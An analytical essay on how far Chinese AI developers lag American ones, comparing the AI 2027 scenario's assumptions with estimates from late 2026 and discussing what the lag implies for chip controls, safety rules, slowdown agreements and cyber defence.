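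Much of the plot follows from those two numbers. China's leaders see that the country is short of chips and falling behind, so they nationalise AI research. DeepCent gets almost half of the country's AI computing power and more than 80% of its new chips. But OpenBrain's models are better at speeding up research, so China still falls behind on methods, and its spies prepare to steal an American model. They eventually take one called Agent-2, and the rivalry intensifies.

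AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* explains why China would be only three to six months behind the United States through 2028 despite having far fewer chips. It gives slightly different shares of advanced chips for 2024, with 75% in the United States, 15% in China and 10% everywhere else. In the scenario, China puts two-thirds of its share, or 10% of the world total, into one project, while the leading American company has 15% to 20% of the world total. The United States therefore has five times as many advanced chips as China, but its leading company has at most twice as many as the Chinese project.

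The other reason is that competitors can learn research methods by reading published papers, talking to a rival's model and hiring one another's staff. The authors think this is why all the big companies in both countries are within about a year of each other.

By late 2026, several of these assumptions had held up well. The comparison below includes Romeo Dean's forecast of the world's computing power, from his compute supplement to the scenario.

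| | *AI 2027* | Estimates available by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese lag in 2026 | About 6 months | 6 to 7 months on average (ECI), 6 to 8 months (CAISI) |
| China's share of computing power | About 12% | Just over 5% owned, about 14% available for use |
| World total at the end of 2025 | 18 million H100e | 20 million sold, 12 to 16 million running |
| Organisation of Chinese AI | Merging into one national project | Several competing companies |

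The AI Futures Project has also reviewed its own estimates. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, by Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead, called the six-month lag "basically right" and the 12% share of computing power still reasonable. It cited an analysis that found a gap of about four months on the ECI. The three authors suspected that this was too short, because a China only four months behind should already have had a model as good as Mythos Preview, and they thought it did not.

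They concede that the Chinese government does not seem to have consolidated the country's AI projects or made computing power a top priority. Consolidation was a large part of the scenario's explanation for the short lag, but the lag stayed near six months while Chinese developers competed with each other and chips were divided among them. The lag was also easy to predict correctly, since Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023.

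Overall, the authors judge that AI has progressed at 70% to 90% of the speed in the scenario. Their next milestone is an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. At 75% of the scenario's speed, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

According to Europe 2031, the AI Futures Project assumes that China's share of chips will grow from 11% in 2026 to nearly 16% by the end of the decade, while the American share falls from 87% to 84%. The American share would then drop from about eight times China's to about five times.

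### A six-month lag when research speeds up

In *AI 2027*, a lag of a few months matters much more once AI does a large part of the research. The scenario measures the speedup from AI with a progress multiplier. A multiplier of 5 means a company makes as much progress on methods in one month as it would in five months without AI. Six months at that speed equals 30 months of ordinary research.

Suppose a follower is six months behind the leader, whose research becomes five times as fast today. The follower's response determines whether it ends up 30 months' worth of research behind. The table shows three possibilities after one year.

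| What the follower does | Lag after a year | Gap in ordinary research |
|---|---|---|
| Speeds up fivefold on reaching the capability the leader has today | 6 months | 30 months |
| Copies the leader's advances fast enough to match its pace from the start | 1.2 months | 6 months |
| Continues at the old speed | 10.8 months | 54 months |

In the first case, the follower spends six months reaching the leader's starting point. By then the leader has done 30 months' worth of further research. The follower then speeds up as well, so the lag in calendar time stays at six months, but each month now contains five times as much progress. In the second case, the gap in research doesn't grow, so the leader's faster pace shortens the lag.

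The 30-month figure exaggerates the effect on overall capability because the multiplier applies only to methods, and models also improve when developers use more computing power. Earlier estimates for OpenAI's models suggested that extra computing power provides about 6 of the 14 points the frontier gains each year on the ECI. If AI multiplied the other 8 points, from better methods, by five, the frontier would gain 46 points a year, a little over three times its present speed. Six months would then bring about as much progress as 20 months do now.

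Copying may also become harder when it matters most. Chinese developers can now distil American models because they can buy access to them. If a company kept its best research model private, rivals could not train on the model's answers. They would have to steal the model, hire people who had worked on it, or work out its methods from weaker public models. Release dates would also understate the lag, because the leader would be using unreleased models for its research.

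AI Futures Project expects some leaks to continue even if governments impose much tighter security. A company could isolate its researchers on a military base and take away their phones, but many would quit. A fixed number of chips also limits what faster research can achieve, since researchers need computing power to test their ideas. In the group's model, a thousand times as many top researchers speeds up progress only 25-fold.

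A fivefold speed-up in research had not happened by August 2026. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives Kokotajlo's median estimate that AI had doubled coding speed at the leading companies and that the extra speed was doubling every five months. At that rate, coding would be five times as fast by about June 2027. Research as a whole would take longer to speed up that much, because experiments still take time to run.

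### From test scores to national output

Economic models can also use estimates of the gap. Qian and Liu (2025), in *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness*, simulate the American and Chinese economies in a future where AI agents produce goods and services alongside people. In the most relevant version of their model, the output of the AI agents is proportional to a productivity parameter. The parameter is 688 for the United States, and they calculate China's from the gap in test scores:

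China's parameter = 688 / (1 + gap).

They cite the gap on Arena, which fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. They base the parameter on the average gap across four other tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. That average fell from 21.7% at the end of 2023 to 3.4% a year later, so China's parameter rises from 565 to 665. In the simulation, this increases China's output substantially.

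No evidence supports inferring productivity from scores. A model that scores 3% lower on an exam could be almost as useful at work, or it could fail at most of the long tasks a company wants to automate. Percentage differences in Arena scores would be an even worse basis, because Arena's scale has no natural zero.

The choice of test greatly affects the result. LiveBench's October 2026 scores, 83.4 for the best American model and 81.1 for the best Chinese one, would put China's parameter at 669. The Artificial Analysis scores from a month later, 65 and 47, would put it at about 497. Chinese AI agents would produce 26% less with the Artificial Analysis scores than with the LiveBench scores.

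The formula also treats a difference in percentage points as a ratio. Qian and Liu describe the 2023 gap on one of the tests as 17.5 percentage points, then use it as if the American score were 17.5% higher than the Chinese one. If the scores had been 90% and 72.5%, for example, the American score would have been 24% higher.

To project the gap over time, they fit a curve with three parameters to the two yearly averages, so many different curves would pass through both points. Their curve puts the gap at about 0.03% by the end of 2025, or effectively full parity, but the best Chinese model was 8.6 points behind on the ECI at that time.

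Even the American figure of 688 has a weak basis. Qian and Liu took each country's output in 2019, subtracted what its workers and capital would have produced at 2010 levels of efficiency, and credited the rest to an assumed 100 million AI agents. ChatGPT did not exist until 2022, so most of that extra output must have had other causes. The simulation can show how its parts interact, but its finding that China could catch up with or overtake the United States is poor evidence about the real economies.

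### The case for tighter chip controls

In a post about AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argues that US controls on chip sales have been very successful. It says Chinese laboratories have come close to American ones only because of their talent, loopholes in the controls and large-scale distillation. Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028 and wants the United States to stay ahead. It also competes with the Chinese companies that the controls restrict.

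The AI Futures Project would prefer the US and China to stop racing. But for readers who care mainly about winning, *Why America Wins* calls enforcement of the chip controls the most important measure available. It expects a slight American lead in 2027 to shrink almost to nothing by 2030 if enforcement is poor, and a large lead lasting until 2035 or beyond if enforcement is strong. It cites a CNAS proposal to improve enforcement for $57 million.

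A different estimate of the lag, such as three months or 12, would not settle the debate over export controls. At three months, supporters could say that loopholes had let China catch up, and opponents could say that controls don't work. At 12 months, supporters could say that controls had worked, and opponents could say that the existing rules were strict enough. Settling the debate would require knowing how much controls have lengthened the lag, which no test of released models can measure.

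The rough rule used earlier, 9 ECI points for each tenfold increase in computing power, suggests that controls have a limited effect on the lag. For the lag to grow from three months to 12, China's models would have to score about 10 points lower, which would take a cut in its computing power by a factor of about 15. The rule leaves out the effect of chips on research and on the number of users a country can serve. Those effects would grow if AI agents started doing most of the research.

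### The case for lighter regulation

Samuel Field of the Pinsker Centre, a think tank based in Britain, argues that the United States is ahead but will stay ahead only if policymakers keep acting. He urges Congress to avoid regulation that hinders progress and to keep important technology away from China.

The AI Now Institute, a research group that criticises the power of large technology companies, says industry cynically uses the race with China to argue against antitrust enforcement. It says the same reasoning is also used to resist privacy rules and win public funding.

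In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Astral Codex Ten's author Scott Alexander, who also worked on *AI 2027*, estimates that concrete safety proposals would affect the race by perhaps 1% or 2%, compared with a tenfold American advantage in computing power. If safety rules made American developers 2% slower, they would lose about a week of progress a year, so a three-month lead would last more than 12 years.

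If safety rules really delay developers that little, the case for them is much the same whether the lead is three months or 12. The size of the lead matters more for rules that stop work for long periods. A three-month ban on training new models would use up all of a three-month lead but only a quarter of a 12-month one. A three-month review before release would use up less of the lead than a ban, because developers could continue their research while they waited.

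### The case for slowing down

Other people want the United States to use its lead to reduce risk. The Institute for Progress (IFP) reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. IFP recommends that American officials use their existing talks with China to agree on guidelines for rapid gains in capability and prepare ways to verify compliance.

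Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a summary of the same proposals, also calls for extending the American lead. A longer lead would give the United States more time to manage risks and a stronger position in negotiations. The reasoning is similar in *Racing to the Precipice*, where a leader that is further ahead can take more precautions.

The length of the lag matters most for a country that slows down alone. If American developers stopped completely and Chinese developers kept their usual pace, a three-month lead would last three months and a 12-month lead a year. If American developers slowed to half speed instead, each lead would last twice as long. A three-month lead might cover one round of safety tests, but probably not a new research programme.

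A government planning a slowdown would need the forward-looking lag, not the backward-looking lag that analysts usually report. In scaling01's July estimates, the forward-looking lag was about twice as long. Followers that depend on copying the leader might also slow down when it does, since they would have less to copy.

No American company can use the whole national lead by itself, because its closest rivals are also American. A company that paused for six months would probably fall behind several of them long before a Chinese company caught up. A unilateral US slowdown would therefore need a rule or agreement covering all the leading American developers.

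If China slowed down too, the lag would matter much less. *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario from AI Futures Project, recommends, but does not predict, that the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. A short lag could make China more willing to sign such an agreement, since it would have less reason to fear being stuck in second place. But it would also make cheating more tempting, because a small secret advance could put either country ahead.

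### Warning time for cyber defenders

Cyber defenders can use the lag between open and closed models to prepare, and UK AISI estimates that lag at four to seven months. An organisation that needs six months to replace a vulnerable system would finish three months too late if the lag were three months, but six months early if it were 12. Defenders have to plan for the shortest likely lag rather than the average, because attackers can choose whichever open model is best at the task. The average is useful for deciding how much to spend on faster repairs.

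The warning period starts when defenders learn what the closed model can do. Anthropic's partners could start looking for weaknesses as soon as they received Mythos Preview. Everyone else had to rely on what Anthropic and its partners told them. If a company keeps such a model secret for three months, outside defenders can lose most of a four-month warning.

Keeping chips from China would lengthen this warning period only while the best open-weight models were Chinese. Mistral published Large 4's weights in October, and any American company could end the warning period by publishing a stronger model, no matter how far behind China was.
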